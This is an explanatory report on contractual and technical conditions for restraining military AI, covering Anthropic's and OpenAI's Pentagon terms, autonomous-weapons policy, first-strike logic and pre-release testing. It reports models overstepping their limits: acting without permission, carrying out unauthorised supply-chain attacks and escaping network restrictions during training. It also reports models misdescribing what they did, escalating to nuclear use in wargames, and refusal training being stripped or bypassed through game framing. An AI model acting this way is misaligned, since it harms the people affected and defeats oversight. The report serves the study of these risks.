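# Conditioning AI deployment on restraint: how the conditions are written, tested and enforced

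## What a condition on deployment consists of

In early 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, would supply them to the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) only if lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans remained excluded. The department refused and demanded an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets the customer use a system for anything the law permits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic held that Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose, while the department held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

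Anthropic's demand was a restraint condition, meaning a term under which a supplier provides a system, or keeps providing it, only as long as a named action does not take place. The supplier may be a company or a government, and the recipient an army, an ally or a private customer. The most serious action a condition can name is a first strike, an attack made before the other side has attacked. Governments attached such terms to weapons and to promises of protection long before AI existed. An AI model differs from a shipment of shells in that whoever holds a copy can run it out of the supplier's sight, and the model can do things that nobody ordered.

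### The four parts

A restraint condition has four parts: a forbidden action, someone to detect it, a consequence for a breach, and what each side can do instead of agreeing. The text of the condition usually omits the fourth.

Developers normally write the forbidden action into a usage policy, the contractual list of what a customer may and may not do with a system. The policy for the Department of War was looser than the one for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the two remaining exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and left operational decisions to the military. A ban on a whole area of use can work that way because the parties can settle most of its meaning in advance. But whether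 a particular missile launch counts as a first strike depends on what the other side did in the hours before it, so whoever applies a ban on striking first has to judge an operation, which Amodei said no company should do.

Detection was the weak part of Anthropic's condition. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge described the usage policy for the department as a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means, and said Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model. A supplier in that position depends on the recipient's honesty or a leak to learn of a violation. People would notice a first strike, but only after the missiles had done their damage. The two governments would probably disagree about who started it, and the model's part in the planning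 might stay secret even if the attack was public.

After a breach, a company can close the customer's account, withhold the next version or sue. A government can also withdraw other kinds of support. The effect of each penalty depends on what the recipient already has. The Claude models that the department runs are static and do not degrade with time, and Anthropic cannot shut them down. A customer that broke the condition would keep a working model, so the penalty would apply to future supply.

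Both sides had alternatives to agreement. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a government finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the models without the restrictions. Anthropic could give up an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Amodei offered to keep the models available at nominal cost while the department moved to another supplier. A recipient with good substitutes can refuse a condition at the start, so it has no need to break it later. A supplier with no serious competitor can ask for much more, at least from a customer that cannot compel it.

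### Conditions on the user, on the system and on oneself

The condition "Do not use this system to strike first" applies to the user, who can break it even if the model works exactly as its developer intended.

A condition on the system concerns the model's own behaviour. The supplier releases the model only if it does not act in certain ways, such as opening fire without an order. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give a hypothetical case that shows why the user's promise does not cover this. An AI-powered weapon patrolling a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or advise the soldiers beside it to do so. If it fires by itself, the neighbouring state comes under fire even though no commander has chosen to attack and nobody has broken a promise about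 use.

Whether an attack is the user's act or the system's can also change during a single mission. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that such a weapon may switch between a mode in which a human authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out. A condition on the user covers the first mode reasonably well, but the second also needs a condition on the system. Software that advises commanders falls between these cases, since it can shape a decision to kill without carrying it out.

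Anthropic's two exclusions were conditions on the user, though much of the reasoning behind them concerned Claude itself. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If that were the only objection, the condition could lapse once a model was reliable enough. The company's objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model would not resolve that second concern, so the surveillance exclusion might outlast the one on autonomous warfare.

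The remaining kind is a condition that a state places on itself to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this strategy for the United States, which would promise not to threaten the survival of other nations even if it had AI systems that made doing so easy. The same state makes the promise and controls the system. A foreign government, which has good reason to be suspicious, has to detect any breach from outside, and there is no contract to cancel if the promise is broken.

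Patell and Guest distinguish two kinds of guarantee that a state could make about its AI systems, and the distinction applies equally well to a condition that a company places on a model before release. A capability guarantee is that the system cannot do something dangerous, such as design a weapon that would upset the nuclear balance. A propensity guarantee is that the system could do it but refuses, even when its operator asks.

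Developers would find it hard to guarantee either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it will refuse to use them. Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so a developer would have to remove them deliberately, and a model that only helps with ordinary research may still contribute to a weapon. Training a model to refuse is easier and leaves its useful abilities in place, but no developer knows how to make refusals reliable, and users have repeatedly got models to do what developers had tried to prevent.

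### First strike, preemption and prevention

A first strike is any attack made before the other side has attacked, with or without nuclear weapons. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a first strike, even though Kuwait was not about to attack anyone.

A preemptive attack is a first strike meant to forestall an attack the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of much of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack is aimed at a threat that may arise later. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. A condition that forbids first strikes without qualification forbids both kinds, including the preemptive attack that a frightened government is most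 likely to regard as self-defence.

Fear can push a state to move first even if it would much rather have peace. Suppose that a government gives peace a value of P, a war that it starts itself a value of F, and a war that the enemy starts a value of S, where P is the best of the three and S the worst. It puts the chance that the enemy will attack at p. Waiting is then worth pS + (1 − p)P on average, and striking first is worth F. Striking looks better whenever

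p > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values peace at 0, a war it starts at −40 and a war the enemy starts at −100. It strikes if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 40 per cent likely, since 40/100 is the threshold. If both sides then get a weapon that can disable most of the opponent's forces in the first hour, a war the government starts is worth −10, and the threshold drops to 10 per cent. Forces that can survive a surprise attack raise the threshold. If a war the enemy starts is worth −50 and one the government starts is worth −40, as in the first case, the threshold is 80 per cent.

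The enemy makes the same calculation. Each government knows that the other is frightened and so has reason to think an attack more likely, which raises p on both sides. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A condition against striking first is meant to break this loop by lowering p, but it can do so only if the other side knows about the condition and believes it will hold.

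The condition also leaves the recipient worse off. With the first set of numbers and an even chance of an enemy attack, the average loss is 50 from waiting and 40 from striking, so a government that has promised to wait loses 10 more on average. It will want something in return, which in alliances is often a promise of protection.

A state may consider a preventive attack because it fears being in a weaker position some years from now, even if it doesn't expect an enemy to attack soon. Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. If foreign governments came to think that the United States was about to gain such a lead through AI, they might choose war to prevent it, even if that war could turn nuclear.

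A rival government only has to believe that the United States will gain such an advantage to have a reason for preventive war. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, and the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. A promise not to attack this year does little to reassure a government with this fear, because it worries about what the United States will want, and be able to do, once it has the lead. Only a condition that the leading state places on itself, and that will outlast the shift in power, addresses that worry.

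### Where the system runs

How much of a condition the supplier can enforce depends heavily on whose machines run the model.

| Form of deployment | What the supplier can still see | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-run cloud: the model stays on servers that the developer controls | Requests and answers as they happen, within the privacy terms | Filters, the model version and the customer's access, at any time |
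| Classified cloud: a cloud company hosts the model on servers reserved for secret government work | What the customer or the cloud company passes back | Nothing in the running copy, if the supplier has no access; it can offer a replacement |
| Isolated network: the customer's own machines, with no outside connection | Nothing, short of an inspection or a report from the customer | Nothing until the customer carries in a new version |
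| Edge device: the model runs on the drone or vehicle itself | Logs, if the device comes back and the customer shares them | Nothing in flight; later versions only if the customer loads them |
| Published weights: anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model | Nothing | Nothing; it cannot recall the copies |

Claude has run under two of these regimes, or something close to them. Anthropic runs the commercial version with a full safety stack, which is the training, filters and monitoring that a developer puts around a model. The filters detect in real time activity that the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervene. They can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

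Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, reaches the department through partner companies' platforms and has far fewer safeguards. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also cannot patch the model as a software company patches a program. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it. On these facts, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no way for Anthropic to interfere with a model already in use.

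The supplier still has meaningful influence before delivery. In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order against Anthropic under another statute. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also relied on the theoretical possibility of updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note on the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The technical premise is sound whatever happens to the legal conclusion, because a refusal trained into a model is present in every copy, including copies on an isolated network or a drone, where the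 developer cannot run its own filters.

A restraint trained into a model stays with it only until someone removes it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that developers commonly use to produce refusals. If the weights are published, any member of the public with some skill and a modest budget can do this. So can a government that holds the files on its own network, unless something stops its engineers from altering them. Edge devices are a growing part of the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter and Russia's Lancet loitering munition among the AI-enabled weapons already in service. A supplier that wanted to forbid first strikes with a drone of that kind would have to settle nearly everything before handing it over.

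## Defining the forbidden action

A supplier that cannot monitor how its model is used has to rely on the wording of the condition, and a loose phrase can allow most of what the supplier meant to forbid. In early 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted to keep their models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but they wrote the two limits very differently.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote

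Anthropic's limits apply even to uses the law allows. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. It also objects to surveillance that Amodei believed was already partly legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. A ban on unlawful surveillance would not prevent this.

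Both terms are imprecise. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is still in the loop to some degree, and Amodei did not say how many people must be watched before surveillance becomes "mass". There is also no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But a dispute over these words would at least be about what the customer did with Claude, and the department could not settle it by changing its own rules.

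OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the contract language the company published on 28 February and extended on 2 March. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and then added limits.

| Subject | Anthropic's exclusions | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, March addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | None |
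| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained" monitoring of US persons' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with bought data |
| Other decisions | None | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | None |

OpenAI announced an unqualified red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the clause in the contract is much narrower. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so to show a breach OpenAI would first have to find another rule requiring human control of the weapon in question. The department writes its own policy, so it can narrow the ban without renegotiating the contract. The clause also bars the technology only from "independently" directing weapons, and a model that proposes targets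 to an operator, who then presses a button, is arguably not doing that.

In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, expected the company to accept its models as parts of an autonomous weapon and look for a carve-out within it. Her example is a military trial of drone swarms that used an OpenAI open-source model, apparently to turn spoken commands into digital ones. Whether this helps build a weapon depends on whether one sees the model as part of the weapon or as a separate tool.

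The March addition provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on someone's purpose. Suppose analysts use the model to search foreign communications, and it also builds profiles of 40,000 Americans who wrote to the people under investigation, though nobody set out to make them. To show a breach, OpenAI would have to prove that someone intended to make the profiles, using records it may not hold.

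The same addition does address Amodei's concern, because it covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. The February text barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of "private information", so the department could have argued that records on open sale are not private. OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

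OpenAI claims that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. In the published clauses, only the testing requirement supports this claim. It cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023, so a later version would not obviously replace it. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" do not fix a version, because they are part of the statutes' names and Congress has amended both statutes many times. OpenAI could reply that courts often presume that parties contract with the law of the day in mind, but a drafter who wanted certainty would write "as in effect on 28 February 2026" after every reference. The full contract is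 not public and may contain similar wording.

Department policy has already begun to change. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the doctrine becomes practice, though, department policy will require human control in fewer cases, and OpenAI's clause will cover less.

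### Directive 3000.09

The most important policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. This definition is wider than Amodei's because it includes weapons that an operator can override.

The directive permits such weapons but requires that the people who command and operate them be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

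Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

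In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Congress has since passed a provision on the notification of waivers, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 version, like the 2012 original, leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. The wording of OpenAI's clause can therefore be read in two ways. A department lawyer could argue that a rule about appropriate human judgment does not require human control, so once the senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, no policy bars an OpenAI model from directing it. OpenAI could answer that human judgment over the use of force amounts to human control,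 and it says its technical safeguards would prevent such a use anyway.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion may cover software that picks targets and passes them to a human. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would cover much of the same software by applying closer oversight to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it.

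On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early October. US Senator Gallego (2026) had warned Hegseth in June about a rushed revision. He argued that an adversary might trick hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops to get host countries to close their bases and airspace to US forces.

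Legislation could give OpenAI's clause a firmer rule to refer to. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee put rules on human judgment into its fiscal 2027 defence bill, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. A treaty looks less likely to help. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations to UN talks on autonomous weapons secured the removal of a requirement that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike.

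### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement was political and included no definitions or means of inspection. A month later Congress put a related principle into law, though without a penalty. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

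In October 2024, the Biden administration had also issued a more specific rule, in a framework accompanying its National Security Memorandum 25. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework, but the statute remains in force.

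These texts settle who decides, and a president who personally orders a nuclear attack on a country at peace complies with all of them.

### Why "no first strike" is harder to write

No published AI contract is known to ban first strikes specifically. Neither Anthropic's two exclusions nor the clauses OpenAI has published do so. Amodei lists operational planning among the department's uses of Claude, and neither of Anthropic's exclusions would apply if Claude helped plan a surprise attack that humans then carried out.

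A ban on use without human approval or outside a given area depends on facts that a system can record at the time, such as the name of the officer, the hour, the target and the coordinates. A "no first strike" condition depends on what somebody else did earlier, possibly far away. If a patrol boat sinks, the parties may disagree about who sank it. They may also disagree about whether a cyberattack on a radar network, a raid by a militia that a neighbour pays, or an attack on an ally counts as a first strike. A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is easier to word, since few people would dispute that a nuclear explosion has happened.

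A strict ban avoids questions about the law of self-defence, but few governments would sign it. Most would want an exception for self-defence, which would require the parties to agree on when an attack is imminent.

Lawyers were arguing about when a state may act in self-defence long before AI. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some read this literally and say a state must wait until the attack has begun. Others hold that an older customary right to act before an attack survives, and trace it to the *Caroline* affair of 1837. British forces had crossed into New York State and destroyed a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

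In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the definition of an imminent attack had to change to account for enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without visible preparation. In 2004 a UN panel accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but not against a more distant threat. Some governments also consider whether waiting would lose the last chance to stop the attack. Under that test, an attack still weeks away might count as imminent. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on imminent attacks in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, because the parties had not raised the issue.

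A condition could avoid the question of who moved first by naming an outcome, as Patell and Guest do with national survival. But a limited strike could kill thousands of people without threatening a nation's survival, so it would not break the condition.

### Six launchers

Suppose satellite images show six mobile missile launchers beside what look like fuel trucks. No missile has been launched. An officer gives the images to a planning model and asks it for aim points, a choice of weapons and a time of attack.

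The condition "no use without human approval" is met once the officer reads the plan and her commander orders the strike. A supplier with access to the logs could confirm this in minutes. What the officer approved may still matter. If she chose those six launchers, they are probably what the Department of Defense calls a specific target group, and a weapon that engages only them is semi-autonomous. If she told a weapon to attack any launcher of that model that begins fueling, she chose a type of target, so the weapon would be autonomous and would normally need senior review.

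"No use outside this area" is simpler still, because software can compare six positions with a boundary. However, the condition permits an unprovoked attack on launchers inside the area and forbids a strike on launchers two kilometres outside it, even after the first missile has been launched. Launchers can also cross the boundary after the attack is planned but before it is carried out, so the text has to specify when their position counts.

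A strict "no first strike" condition forbids the attack, since the other side has not attacked, but it is less clear whether it also forbids the plan. The recipient could use the same aim points to retaliate, so a ban on preparing them would weaken its ability to deter an attack. But if the condition bans only the strike, the model will have finished its work before the condition applies.

With an exception for self-defence, the parties have to decide what the trucks mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance of an attack today at 2 per cent before they see the images. They expect to see fuelling on 95 per cent of days when the enemy attacks and, because of exercises, on 5 per cent of other days. The chance of an attack, given the fuelling, is then

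(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28.

In the earlier example, a government with much to gain from surprise strikes when the probability of an enemy attack is above 10 per cent, and one with less to gain strikes when it is above 40 per cent. At 28 per cent, the first government attacks and the second waits. The law sets no percentage for "imminent". If exercises involved fuelling on only 1 per cent of other days, the probability would be 66 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on the enemy's habits, which the supplier is unlikely to know. The model may know only what the officer tells it, and she could tell it that the first missile has already been launched.

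### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic excluded. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Common Dreams reported that he also said the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The dispute was largely about who had the authority to set and interpret the limits.

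Voters can remove a government, and a chain of command makes particular people answerable for an attack, but neither check applies to a software company. Governments also see intelligence that suppliers do not. If several suppliers wrote their own rules, a commander might find in a crisis that one model would help and another would not. Company policy can also change quickly. Shoker recalls that OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped the prohibition in 2024. She calls the companies' public descriptions vague by design and argues that democracy cannot depend on the goodwill of chief executives.

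Suppliers know better than most customers where their models fail. Amodei refused to provide Claude for fully autonomous weapons partly because he thought it would endanger American troops and civilians. A company is ordinarily free to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

Leaving the matter to government may also mean leaving it to the department that wants to use the system. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and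 the tenets are non-binding guidance.

The argument from democracy therefore supports a statute much better than it supports a directive that the department can rewrite in 90 days. The argument is strongest for first strikes, because a supplier that applied a ban on them case by case would be judging whether a country may go to war, usually with less information than the government it was overruling. A supplier's refusal deserves more weight when it concerns reliability.

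Mass surveillance is harder to classify, because Amodei's objection covers a use that may be lawful and that a reliable model would perform well. Anthropic's refusal set a limit where Congress had not. Its case for setting that limit would be weaker if Congress debated the purchase of Americans' data and chose to allow it.

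## Testing a system before releasing it

A supplier can test a model's reliability before any customer receives it, and can make release depend on the result with a rule of the form "if the system does X in tests, we do not deploy it". Testing suits conditions on the system, such as a rule that a model must not open fire without an order, because the developer can set up the situation and watch what happens. It is of little use for enforcing conditions on the user, because testing a model won't reveal whether the government that buys it is planning a surprise attack.

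### If-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In one of his examples, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer makes sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

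Under most company frameworks now, a model that crosses a threshold needs more safeguards but is rarely banned. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find new vulnerabilities and attack secure systems without step-by-step human help, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still released it, which the framework allows if the safeguards are adequate.

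Those thresholds measure capability, but a military planning model must be able to plan an attack. The danger lies in when it recommends one, so a release condition against striking first would have to measure that propensity. No developer is known to have published a threshold for it.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release because the model had fallen short in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

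The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, and it used external tools when that was unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation.

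The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the job is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. An agent that has learned to persist may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. A military customer would face the same trade-off if it wanted a planning agent to keep working when a database goes offline without breaking into an ally's network to get the data.

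OpenAI's decision is close to a pure release condition, since the model showed a forbidden behaviour in tests and the company did not release it. But OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. Jain's published remarks give no failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the model fell.

GPT-6.1 Astra was built on GPT-6 Astra, which the UK government's AI Security Institute tested in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. In 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the real target later installs, although the task did not authorise one. The rate was 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued even when explicitly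 told that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what ChatGPT users would encounter, though they are more informative about a model on an isolated military network.

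A test before release can also come too late, because a system can get past its restrictions during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent still in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Mint.

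On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI claimed that the new model followed users' directions more closely in slides, documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work. Bloomberg reports no result for the scope tests that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The successor arrived seven weeks after the announcement, so OpenAI kept the condition with a fairly short delay, and a company facing a year's delay might decide differently.

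### Models in command of a simulated crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models act as military and foreign-policy decision-makers for simulated countries. The models could sign trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies several times.

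Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer test at King's College London with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Each side had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

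Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The 95 per cent may slightly overstate use, because it counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the options above that point are threats. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a simulated accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the most extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

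The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". A model that plays to win under such rules has good reason to use nuclear weapons, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

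These results also cover nuclear use in general, not only first strikes. When Gemini chose all-out war, it reasoned that the opponent had already been using nuclear weapons and was about to do worse. In another game with the same scenario, Claude first sent its forces back to their starting positions because the intelligence about an imminent attack had significant gaps. Under a condition with an exception for self-defence, a model would have to judge whether the evidence of an attack was strong enough to act on.

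Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, came closer to testing an unprovoked nuclear attack. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Each model chose only the last move, after nine rounds of scripted escalation, and launching always won. Five models launched in 68 to 100 per cent of runs in every version, including one in which their side was about to win anyway. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A developer who tested only the direct question might have seen only refusals and passed the model.

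The largest test suggests the opposite. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios in which real countries were the decision-makers. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. In these crises, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

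Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues repeated Payne's tournament, but all three studies included GPT-5.2.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on one move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
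| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

Payne's rows use his threshold, so they may include threats, and they are based on very few games. The scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so time pressure may not explain all of the increase from 17 to 100 per cent.

Some of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues comes from counting games in one case and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

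1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47.

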